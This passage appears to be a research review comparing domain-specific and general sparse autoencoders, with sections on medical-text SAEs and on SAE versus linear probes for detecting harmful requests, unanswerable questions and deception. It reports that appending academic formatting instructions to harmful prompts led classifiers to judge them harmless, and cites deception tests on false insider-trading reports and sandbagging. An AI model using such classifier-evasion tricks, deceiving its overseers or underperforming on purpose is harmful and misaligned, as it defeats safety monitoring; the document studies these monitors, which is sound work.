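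The difference is larger and more lasting for the narrow dictionaries. Retraining did little for the narrow general dictionary, which reached only 57.1% on the worst group. The narrow SSAE reached 88.5%, nearly matching a general dictionary eight times as wide.

It is weaker evidence that retrieved text helps, though. Cutting a dictionary to an eighth of its latents removes directions that the remaining latents relied on, and only the SSAE was fine-tuned after the cut. Fine-tuning the narrow dictionary on random passages from the Pile might have repaired much of the damage. The full-width comparison also lacks this control, but the physics experiment included it.

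The test also doesn't measure how readable the latents are. In ordinary use, a person reads the latents' descriptions and decides which ones concern gender. Muhamed and colleagues instead ranked the latents by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced set, and tried removing between 1 and 200 of them. They used the balanced set for both kinds of dictionary, so the comparison is fair. But someone who had those balanced labels could train the classifier on them directly, which gave 91.9% on the worst group.

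### Whether fine-tuning yields new latents

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that a dictionary learns rare concepts when it is fine-tuned. Drori compared fine-tuning with two other methods in *domain specific saes* and found that it hardly changes the latents. The two studies used the same layer of the same model, and both covered physics. According to Drori, fine-tuning makes all the general latents "ever-so-slightly more physics-y" without adding any that are about physics.

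*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025), which introduced SAE Boost, warns that full fine-tuning may degrade existing latents. The amount of training may explain why its fine-tuned SAEs changed more than Drori's. It is unlikely to explain Drori's disagreement with Muhamed and colleagues, who trained their physics SSAEs on about as much text as Drori used.

A better explanation is that the two studies measured different parts of the SAE. Drori found that the encoder changed least, while the logit lens uses only the decoder. If fine-tuning turns many decoder directions slightly towards physics, rare physics terms can enter the latents' top ten tokens while the latents stay active on the same passages. Both findings would then be correct, but a person reading those passages would find no new concepts in the SSAE.

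Muhamed and colleagues' own examples partly support Drori. They list Claude's descriptions of whichever of the first ten latents were active on physics papers. In the general dictionary, six were active. After ordinary fine-tuning, four of these kept almost the same description: the digit 0 in citations, mathematical notation, commas after technical phrases, and abbreviated references. The other two changed, one from punctuation to the word "by" before a variable, and the other from parts of noun phrases to digits. A seventh latent, which had been inactive, now responded to academic words such as "universities" and "theories". In the tilted SSAE, only four of the ten were active, and all four kept their old meanings.

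Ten latents are a tiny sample, and a language model may describe the same latent differently when given different passages. Still, some latents seem to have changed, which goes against the strongest reading of Drori's result. But none of the new descriptions is of a rare physics concept.

The changes may also be real but confined to a few latents. The SSAEs for the biographies had 306 more active latents than the general dictionaries, less than 1% of the latents in a single dictionary. Drori compared histograms of whole dictionaries, which would make such a small change hard to see. Muhamed and colleagues also found that the number of times each latent was active on physics papers was often close to the baseline, with larger changes in a minority of latents.

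The training also differed. Drori trained SAEs with a gated encoder on textbooks, while Muhamed and colleagues trained SSAEs with ReLU encoders on retrieved web text and varied the sparsity penalty during fine-tuning. A different penalty can change which latents are active even on the same text. Neither study applied the other's test to its own SAEs. Measuring the change in the physics SSAEs' encoders and the tokens covered by Drori's fine-tuned SAEs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the training and how much from the measurements.

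## Medical text in Gemma 2

O'Neill and colleagues trained new SAEs from scratch on medical text for two sizes of Gemma 2, and compared them with the Gemma Scope SAEs for the same models. With this approach, it matters less whether fine-tuning creates new latents. They make the strongest published case for replacing general SAEs. They argue that researchers should stop scaling up general SAEs and train domain-specific ones instead, and that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn every concept its subject requires. They have fairly good evidence that domain-specific SAEs reconstruct activations better, but only weak evidence that they can learn every required concept.

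### Exam questions in a fixed format

The text came from six public collections, and nearly all of it is exam material. MedMCQA, which contains questions from medical entrance exams, supplied 183,000 of the roughly 195,000 examples, or 94%. Another 10,200 came from US licensing exams, and only 450 came from PubMedQA, whose questions are about research abstracts. O'Neill and colleagues formatted every example as a single string containing the question, the answer options, the correct answer and any explanation. This gave about 50 million tokens, or 256 per example on average. The text includes no patient records or conversations between doctors and patients, so the domain is narrower than medicine as a whole.

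Each SAE had a JumpReLU encoder and took its input from the residual stream at layer 20. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had two widths, 16,384 and 65,536, and a target L0 of 20. Those for Gemma 2 9B had seven widths, doubling from 16,384 to 1,048,576, and their target L0 rose with width from 20 to about 650. The sparsity penalty grew with the square of the gap between the actual and target L0, so it applied to using too few latents as well as too many.

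Task-specific training used 49 million tokens, about one pass through the data. The general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries had the advantage of at least 80 times as much training, on 4 to 16 billion tokens depending on their width.

### Better reconstruction of medical questions

At every L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs. It is unclear whether this gain is in percentage points or relative. If a Gemma Scope SAE explained 70% of the variance, the medical one would explain 85–90% in the first case and 81–84% in the second. The medical SAEs also recovered more of the model's loss, and their reconstructions had a higher cosine similarity with the original activations.

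A gain of this size is believable. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, where the two SAEs had otherwise identical settings, training on chat data raised explained variance on chat by about 6 points. In the SAE Boost experiments, fully fine-tuning a general SAE on chemistry raised explained variance on chemistry text by 27 points.

O'Neill and colleagues also checked whether shrinkage could explain the difference. They calculated the number by which one should divide the reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the activations:

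$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

In the toy case at the start, the SAE reconstructed the activation (3, 4.5) as (3.24, 4.32). The numerator and denominator of $\gamma$ are both 29.16, so $\gamma$ is 1 and rescaling would not improve the reconstruction. If the SAE had returned half that reconstruction, $\gamma$ would be 0.5. The medical and Gemma Scope SAEs all had values close to 1, so shrinkage is not the reason.

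A bigger concern is that the medical SAEs were probably tested mostly on their own training text. O'Neill and colleagues describe no held-out set. They trained on 49 million of roughly 50 million tokens and ran the readability tests on 49 million tokens of a dataset with the same name. This overlap probably accounts for a small part of the gain, because a narrow SAE has little opportunity to memorise individual questions in one pass through the data. Memorisation is a greater risk for the widest SAEs.

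The shared format may matter more. Every example has a similar layout, which an SAE can learn with a few latents that are active hundreds of thousands of times. If the layout tokens accounted for 15% of the variance, and Gemma Scope explained 70% of the variance on them, as it does elsewhere, a medical SAE that reconstructed them perfectly would gain 4.5 points without representing medicine any better. O'Neill and colleagues chose the uniform format so that few latents would have to represent structure. This saves latents but also makes part of the score easy to improve.

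One useful control would be to test both kinds of SAE on medical textbooks or patient notes, where neither has an advantage from the format. Another would be to train an SAE on history questions in the same format. If that SAE did nearly as well on the medical questions as the medical SAE, most of the gain would have little to do with medicine.

### Mononucleosis and the word "often"

To score how readable the latents were, O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe each one from 40 examples, then tested the descriptions on further passages. They report higher F1 scores overall for the medical latents. They also list example latents from both the medical and general-purpose autoencoders, and the table gives six from each.

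| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope SAE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | forms of "get" | 0.99 |
| the femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | forms of "used" | 0.99 |
| negation or lack of association | 0.97 | the word "often" | 0.98 |
| "lapse", as in "prolapse" | 0.97 | statistical measures | 0.97 |
| taste sensations | 0.94 | "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| the enzyme catalase in identifying bacteria | 0.91 | images and imaging in medicine | 0.91 |

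All the listed scores are above 0.9. The ten medical examples average 0.949 and the nine from Gemma Scope average 0.950, so the descriptions fit both sets of latents about equally well. The sets differ in subject, which is useful because someone who wants to know why a model suggests mononucleosis as a diagnosis will learn more from a latent for that disease than from one for "often".

The lists don't establish that Gemma Scope lacks such latents, though. O'Neill and colleagues don't explain how they chose the examples. Three of the ten medical examples aren't clinical: negation, the fragment "lapse", and conjunctions that introduce exceptions. Gemma Scope does have latents for medical imaging and for blockages. A better test would start from a list of medical concepts and find the best latent for each in both dictionaries. O'Neill and colleagues did pair each Gemma Scope latent with a similar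 medical one, but they don't report how many medical latents had no close counterpart.

The scoring also left out the rarest latents, those with fewer than 250 examples, which are the ones a domain dictionary should add. Because the inactive passages were random, a description could be too broad without losing points, like "stop" in the earlier example. If the mononucleosis latent were active only on passages about the blood test, random exam questions would rarely show that "mononucleosis" was too broad a description.

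O'Neill and colleagues say in their discussion that steering experiments confirm that medical latents allow more precise control, but neither the results nor the six appendices contain such an experiment. Their shorter account on the website of the technology company Baseten doesn't describe one either, so the claim has no visible support.

### Predicting the error from the activation

The argument for completeness rests on what the SAEs fail to reconstruct. The method comes from *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), where "dark matter" means the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the error. One finds the linear map $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation, and measures how much of the error's variance the prediction accounts for. Leaving out constant terms, this is

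$$\min_B\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e - Bx \rVert_2^2, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e - Bx \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e \rVert_2^2}$$

A high $R^2$ suggests that the dictionary is missing concepts. If a dictionary can't represent a unit vector $c$ at all, its error is the part of the activation along $c$, which is $(c \cdot x)\,c$. This is a linear function of $x$, so $B$ can predict it perfectly.

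Other errors are harder to predict. Suppose a concept does have a latent, with a JumpReLU threshold of 1, and the concept's strength is 0, 0.8 or 3, each equally often. The latent stays inactive at 0.8, so the error is 0.8 there and zero at the other two strengths. The best straight-line fit to these three points accounts for only 7% of the variation in the error.

Whatever remains after the linear prediction is called nonlinear error. If $U$ is the unexplained variance, the nonlinear error makes up about

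$$N = U\,(1 - R^2)$$

of the activation's variance.

Engels and colleagues tested this on general dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and found $R^2$ values between 0.15 and 0.72. They fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, a precaution that O'Neill and colleagues don't mention. The predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, so they were not mainly a correction for shrinkage.

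To test whether the two parts of the error differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the same layer as in the medical experiment. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%. Latents from the linear part also scored about 5 points higher for readability, though both differences are modest. The SAE for the nonlinear part still explained 41% of the variance, so it evidently captured some structure. Even error that no linear map predicts may therefore contain concepts.

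### Whether a modest dictionary can be complete

The medical SAEs had a lower total error than Gemma Scope, and a lower $R^2$ for that error, but their nonlinear error was a larger share of the activation's variance. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that medical SAEs capture the main linear concepts in clinical text and leave a smaller, mostly nonlinear remainder.

The total unexplained variance can fall while its nonlinear part rises, but only if the linear part falls by more than the total. In an invented example, a Gemma Scope SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, with 18 points linear and 12 nonlinear, and a medical SAE leaves 15%, with 1.5 points linear and 13.5 nonlinear. Any numbers that fit the findings will have a larger nonlinear part for the medical SAE. O'Neill and colleagues call this part smaller, which contradicts their own measure.

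The increase in nonlinear error is also hard to explain if medical training only filled in missing concepts. Engels and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, wider dictionaries learned more concepts but nonlinear error stayed about the same at a given L0. One possible cause is too little training, since an encoder that activates the right latents unreliably would make errors that no linear map can predict.

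Width and L0 also complicate the comparison, because $R^2$ falls as either rises, according to Engels and colleagues. The medical SAEs have targets of up to about 650 active latents, so some might have a low $R^2$ whatever text they were trained on. The two kinds of SAE therefore need to match in width and L0.

Even an $R^2$ of zero would not prove that a dictionary is complete. $R^2$ is an average over all tokens, so, like explained variance, it would barely change if the dictionary lacked latents for many rare diseases. The error analysis is therefore decent evidence that medical SAEs represent more of what is common in exam questions, but not that they represent everything.

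### Training text for a million latents

The narrowest medical SAE had about 3,000 training tokens per latent, and the widest had about 47. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with a million live latents should include concepts that occur only about 47 times in this text. Common latents are active far more often, but a million latents are meant to represent rare concepts too. If learning a concept takes 1,000 examples, as in the earlier illustration, 49 million tokens are enough for only about 49,000 latents.

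*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports a similar limit for web text, using held-out activations from Llama 3.1 8B. With enough training, a dictionary of 16,000 latents needed about 20 million different tokens to come close to its best explained variance, and this requirement roughly doubled each time the width did. By this estimate, 49 million tokens are enough for the two narrowest medical SAEs but not for the other five widths. The medical SAEs were also trained on fewer total tokens than any SAE in that experiment, where the minimum was 128 million, including repeats.

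O'Neill and colleagues propose training next on more than 2 billion tokens of medical text to get finer and more robust latents. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with the claim that a modest dictionary already learns everything the domain needs.

### Later studies of medicine, code and law

Independent tests would be valuable, partly because the paper came from Parsed, a company with an interest in the results. On the Baseten website, O'Neill and colleagues present the method as a way to safeguard medical text generation, a use they did not test. They also write that general SAEs might miss up to 20% of the "important signals", although explained variance doesn't measure importance.

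Research from the health company Doctolib provides some evidence that medical latents work beyond their training text. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on CURE, a collection of clinical questions and passages mostly from research articles, and tested them on five other medical datasets. Their SAEs interpret embeddings, which represent a whole question or passage as one vector for a search engine, instead of the activations for single tokens. In one example, latents for kidney stones and quality of life help to explain why a passage about both ranked first. Bouchacourt and Brison report that the interpretations also held on the other datasets. The Gemma 2 experiment needs this kind of transfer test.

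However, their training also used labels showing which passages answer which questions. The SAEs did much worse at retrieval on CURE without these labels. Their main comparison is between sparse and dense representations, so it is better evidence about transfer than about the choice between domain and general text. Medical training didn't always help. Before any SAE was added, a general embedding model scored 53.1 out of 100 for retrieval on CURE, while a version fine-tuned on clinical data scored 52.5.

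*PSF-Med* (2026) seems to contradict the medical result. It applied a general dictionary from the Gemma Scope family to MedGemma, Google's medical model, and found only 0.54% of the variance unexplained with about 77 latents active per token. If that were typical, there would be almost nothing left for domain training to improve. But a few activations with very large norms can make explained variance this high, as the outliers in Mistral could. The study also describes Gemma Scope 2 as a collection for Gemma 2 models, when it is for Gemma 3, so it isn't clear which dictionary the study used.

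Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs of 32,000 latents on mathematical web text and on Python, with the same L0 and amount of training as an SAE for general web text. On held-out text of the kind each was trained on, the mathematics SAE explained 66.7% of the variance, the Python SAE 71.6% and the web SAE 68.0%. These values come from different data, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that narrow text is always much easier to reconstruct. Testing the web SAE on mathematics and Python would show how much less variance it explains there than the specialised SAEs do.

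Other researchers adapt a general dictionary instead of training a new one. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma Scope dictionaries on data from the task of detecting AI-written text.

General dictionaries may also contain more specialised latents than a short list of examples suggests. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for 26 fact patterns that matter in US trade-secret disputes, such as the defendant bribing an employee. They used public SAEs for two Qwen3 models and Gemma 2 2B. For each pattern, they chose the latent that best separated passages with the pattern from those without it, then tested it on new passages.

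The score is AUC, the probability that a passage with the pattern ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Every pattern had a latent that scored at least 0.86 in each model, and the average at the middle layer was about 0.95. Sets of five random latents averaged only 0.53 to 0.58. The Gemma dictionary has only 16,384 latents, as many as the narrowest medical SAE.

This search was more systematic than the medical examples, but the test was easy. Language models wrote the passages, and a model that used only single words and word pairs classified them almost perfectly. A latent for the word "bribe" might therefore score well without representing any legal concept.

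The general dictionaries also blurred some legal distinctions. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same latent was the best one for both the pattern that someone could discover the secret by reverse engineering and the pattern that the defendant did so. A dictionary trained on court opinions might separate the two, but Zhang and Ashley used only existing SAEs.

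## Detecting harmful and unanswerable requests

Flagging harmful requests, like the legal test, means separating two kinds of text. This doesn't require an SAE, since anyone with labelled examples can train a linear probe with little compute instead. The task is a hard test for a better-matched dictionary because only accuracy counts, not how readable the latents are.

Both methods give each prompt a score:

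$$s_{probe} = w \cdot x + b, \qquad s_{SAE} = v \cdot f(x) + c$$

Training on labelled prompts sets the weights $w$ and $v$ and the constants. A $k$-sparse SAE probe uses only $k$ latents, so a person can look up all of them. It still needs labels to choose and weight the latents. Most of the scores below are again AUC, which depends only on how the prompts rank.

### Extra text on a dangerous subject

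Researchers at Anthropic found few latents specific to biological weapons, even in the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items in general. The researchers then mixed synthetic text about biological weapons into the SAE's ordinary training text, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes. In the new dictionary, the latents that best predicted harmful prompts were specific to biological weapons.

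The frequency rule predicts this, and Anthropic presents such oversampling as a possible solution to the coverage problem. However, the note reports no classifier scores, so it shows only that the latents changed.

A month later, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether such latents improve detection. They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, this time with a dictionary of a million latents, and again oversampled synthetic text on the subject. For each model, they trained one logistic regression on the latents and another on the raw activations, both from the middle layer. The training prompts and most of the test sets were synthetic, but one test set, called "human", was apparently written by people.

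The researchers tried two ways of representing a prompt. One uses only the last token, and the other, max-pooling, takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, the latents did as well as or slightly better than raw activations on the synthetic sets. On the human set, raw activations did better in both models.

Latents had their largest advantage on a synthetic test set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and encodings such as base64, where they scored 0.96 and the raw activations scored 0.90. The dictionary in this test was trained on a mix that Bricken and colleagues describe as 90% biology, so it was closer to a domain dictionary than to a general one with a little extra text.

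Oversampling improved the latent classifier on every test set except the human-written one, which matters because real requests come from people. The SAE, the classifier and the other test sets all used synthetic text, so some of the improvement may come from latents that suit its style. The translated set's language is unfamiliar, but its content is the same as an ordinary synthetic set's.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the SAE's reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the raw activations. They suggest that shrinkage may explain this, because it leaves a small part of each active latent in the error, and a classifier can give that part a large weight. If they are right, accurate detection from the error doesn't imply that the dictionary lacks the relevant concepts.

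### A stronger way to combine tokens

The advantage for latents may be partly due to a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues also max-pooled the raw activations, taking the highest value of each coordinate separately. This makes sense for latents, which are each meant to represent one concept, but not for coordinates.

Suppose a concept has the direction (0.6, −0.8), and a prompt has two tokens with the activations (3, −4) and (0, 0). A latent that measures how far each activation extends along the concept's direction would have values of 5 and 0, and max-pooling would keep the 5. Taking the maximum of each coordinate of the original activations instead gives (3, 0), which extends only 1.8 units along that direction, because the 0 from the token without the concept replaces the −4 that provided most of the evidence for it.

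Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used a better baseline, a probe that learns which tokens matter:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

The vector $q$ determines each token's weight $a_t$, and $v$ is the direction that separates the two classes. Both are learned. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods on a random sample of their classification datasets, using general Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B.

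| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and learned weights | 8.7% |

The paper reports 60 datasets, but these percentages fit one, nine and four out of 46. Either way, the counts are small. The improved baseline removed more than half of the apparent gain from max-pooling. Nobody has tried that baseline on Anthropic's data, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.96 and 0.90 would remain.

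The full collection had 113 datasets, on subjects from grammar to front-page headlines. Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help most when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong, since a classifier that starts from meaningful concepts should have less to learn. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and found no consistent benefit from adding SAE probes to the available methods. With plentiful data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but choosing it for those datasets slightly lowered the average test score.

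The SAE probes also did worse than linear probes when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase. Latents don't always carry over between languages, although Anthropic's translated test might suggest they do. But these experiments used only general dictionaries, so they don't show whether a matched dictionary would do better.

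### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues compared general and adapted dictionaries. They expected a probe with a few latents to generalise well, because it would depend on concepts such as danger or violence rather than on accidental features of the training prompts. They designed their test to give SAEs a chance to show this advantage.

The experiment used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data included harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests also contained jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model comply. Other prompts were harmless but made to look harmful, such as ones asking only how many words a harmful request contains. A harmful request kept its label even if a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing it.

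The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the validation set had 1,014 similar ones. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and harmless transformations that were not in the training data.

The linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent of the general Gemma Scope dictionary did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Fine-tuning the dictionary on conversations improved the best latent considerably. Probes with 5 to 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues estimate that chat data closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and the linear probe.

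They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, to separate the effect of choosing only a few latents from the effect of the reconstruction error. For a reconstruction, the score is

$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot b_{dec} + b$$

so every latent can contribute. The table shows how far these probes fell short of a probe on the original activations. The differences are presumably in AUC.

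| Dictionary | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar prompts, chat data closed only about a fifth of this gap. Out of 1,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, about 49 would be ranked in the wrong order with the general dictionary, 40 with the fine-tuned one, and one with the original activations. On familiar prompts, the fine-tuned dictionary was very slightly worse.

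Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAEs discard relevant information. That is plausible, but the probe's training could also be responsible. On familiar prompts, the reconstructions contain nearly everything needed to tell harmful from harmless, and a probe trained on those prompts may have learned a direction that works less well on unfamiliar ones. Training a second probe on the reconstructions of some unfamiliar prompts would distinguish the two explanations. If it did well on the other unfamiliar prompts, their reconstructions must still contain the relevant information.

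The result differs from Anthropic's partly because the tasks differ. In Gemma, information about harm seems to collect on the marker that ends the user's turn, so max-pooling helped little. Biological weapons are also a specific subject with characteristic vocabulary that is rare on the web, whereas harmful intent can occur in a request on any subject. Oversampling makes a rare subject more frequent, but it is less clear that it helps with a concept that depends on how the parts of a request fit together.

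Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to represent it. The SAE may lack some of the relevant concepts or represent them badly. Or it may represent accidental features of the training prompts just as well as the relevant ones, so that making a probe sparse would not favour the relevant ones. Only the second explanation gives much reason to expect that better-matched training text would improve results.

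These results, together with similar failures elsewhere, led the team to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. However, the linear probe scored 0.999, so no SAE could have shown an advantage in this test, although a harder test could have left room for one.

### Whether a question can be answered

Harmful requests have some typical vocabulary, so a classifier may succeed without detecting anything abstract. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, chose a concept that takes very different forms, which is whether a question is answerable. They trained on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, in which a passage may or may not contain the answer to a question, and tested on four other datasets:

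- IDK has questions in the same style as SQuAD.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- Equation gives the values of some variables and asks for a result that may depend on an undefined one.
- Celebrity asks for the age of a person, who may be a famous actor or someone with an invented name.

The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 and the public Gemma Scope dictionaries of 131,000 latents. The best single latents at layer 31 were right about 80% of the time on new SQuAD examples, compared with about 90% for linear probes. The probes' advantage is unsurprising, because training adjusts all of a probe's weights to this data, while a latent's direction is already fixed.

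Neither method was reliable on the other datasets. Both did well on Equation at layer 31 but considerably worse at layer 20. A few of the leading latents matched the linear probe on IDK and did fairly well on Celebrity, where the probe did badly, but these latents did badly on BoolQ. The linear probes' results also varied considerably with the sample of training examples, so a single comparison between a probe and a latent could easily be misleading.

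The dictionary did contain good latents for the other datasets. When Heindrich and colleagues searched on each dataset separately, they found a latent with over 80% accuracy for each one. But these were not the latents they had found using SQuAD, so someone with only SQuAD's labels would not have known to choose them. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

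One possible reason is feature splitting. Another is that the model has no general concept of answerability and instead represents a missing fact, an undefined variable and an unknown name as separate concepts. Training an SAE on SQuAD alone would not distinguish between these explanations, because it might produce a latent that cleanly detects passages without an answer and works well on similar questions but is useless for equations. Training on all five kinds of question would be a better test, but Heindrich and colleagues used only existing SAEs.

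### Known targets and unknown concepts

The negative results drew several replies. Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the SHIFT method for removing gender from a classifier, objects that sparse probes don't test how well an SAE decomposes activations. He argues that even if every latent were a clear concept and nothing were missing, a classifier with only a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. The experiments would then be evidence about sparse classifiers rather than about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team answers that such a large gap still suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts, and that SAEs ought to be useful for a task as important as detecting harmful intent.

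Another participant points out that the labels reflect people's concept of harm, while the model may use a slightly different one. A linear probe would find the direction that best matches the labels, while an SAE might find the direction the model actually uses. Predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a better test of the SAE.

This objection matters for explaining behaviour because the DeepMind test counted a prompt as harmful even if a jailbreak had led the model to answer it. A latent that accurately indicated the model was about to comply would have lost points. The scores are therefore weak evidence about which dictionary better explains refusal.

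*Position* (2025) argues that a linear probe needs a known target. It separates tasks that take a concept as input, such as training a classifier for harmful requests, from tasks that produce one as output, such as finding an unexpected feature of a dataset. The paper accepts that SAEs may be worse when the concept is known, and attributes their successes to the discovery of unknown concepts.

In their classification experiments, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless data contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training their final classifiers, so the dictionary probably helped the linear probe generalise as well as it did.

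Bricken and colleagues found a latent for academic formatting instructions that their classifier treated as a sign of a harmless prompt. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both this classifier and the raw-activation classifier judged almost all of them harmless, so the latent had helped them find a weakness that the two shared. Similar additions based on the raw-activation classifier, mostly polite thanks, had much less effect.

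A simpler method can sometimes make the same discoveries as an SAE. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the best latent for telling AI-written text from human writing responded mainly to full stops, because the AI texts more often ended with one. They later found that an ordinary linear probe, applied to 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, was also most active on punctuation. Both methods also exposed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising SAE results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

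These alternatives still start from labels for some target. They can show why a classifier confuses two groups, but not what else in the activations might be worth investigating. A dictionary is also practical because many latents already have descriptions. The choice of training text should matter more for discovery than for a probe, since nobody can notice a concept that has no latent. Oversampling gave Anthropic's researchers more specific latents to inspect, whether or not it improved the classifier.

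Marks puts more weight on another use, removing a known concept when people have no data that isolate it. They can read the latents' descriptions and discard the latents for that concept. He considers this a fair test of interpretability, unlike limiting a probe to a few latents. A sceptic in the discussion doubts that this problem will arise often, because collecting suitable data may take no more effort than interpreting the model.

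### Probes on harder data

Linear probes look less dependable in later studies than the DeepMind result suggests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the last layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, using one harmful and one harmless dataset. The classifiers were right more than 98% of the time on prompts similar to the training data. On new datasets that contained only harmful prompts, they caught between 0% and 43%.

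These numbers aren't comparable with an AUC. Suppose a probe flags every prompt that scores above 0.5, and in a new dataset the harmless prompts score 0.1 and the harmful ones 0.4. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1, but the probe flags none of the harmful prompts. Some of the failures may therefore come from a threshold unsuited to the new data.

Apart from the threshold problem, the classifiers had evidently learned the phrasing of harmful datasets. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of prompts with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, the classifiers correctly accepted only 8–37% of the prompts. Accuracy rose to 83–100% when the researchers also reworded the harmless prompts. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as these classifiers on familiar data.

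*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, in four model families, probes for harmful requests kept similar AUCs when moved from a base model to a chat model and to a reasoning model, even though the relevant direction had turned by up to 35°. But a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

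DeepMind's probe probably did better because its training data had consistent formatting and included harmless prompts that looked harmful. This does not show that SAE probes would have done better than linear probes on the harder data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that linear probes did better under several other changes of data.

Human or automated judgement about concepts can help a probe, as Marks expected. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception, including false reports about insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A language model described the 100 leading principal components of the training activations and rated how well each should generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the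 19 with the highest rating and trained a new probe on those alone.

| Test set | All activations | 19 chosen components | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap on one test set and 25% on the other. A probe trained directly on the test domain, using the same 100 components, scored at least 0.869 on every set. The components therefore contained the information, and the original probe had learned the wrong direction. DeepMind's experiment on reconstructions did not include this check.

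Yoo and Skapars used principal components instead of SAE latents, so an SAE may not be necessary for this approach either. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar with general SAEs. On two tasks, dropping the latents that a language model judged least relevant raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost when the data changed. A dictionary trained on text about deception might offer better candidates than either method, but neither study tested one.

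*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example where three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a probe that detects the first and ignores the other two would need weights at right angles to both of the others, which only the zero vector satisfies. If the first and third concepts never occur together in the training data, the probe may seem to work until they do. In a toy experiment, even an SAE trained with the correct answers failed on an unseen combination. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of directions separately for each activation, recovered it. If this holds in real models, some failures on unfamiliar requests come from the SAE's encoder, and better-matched training text would help only by including more of the combinations.

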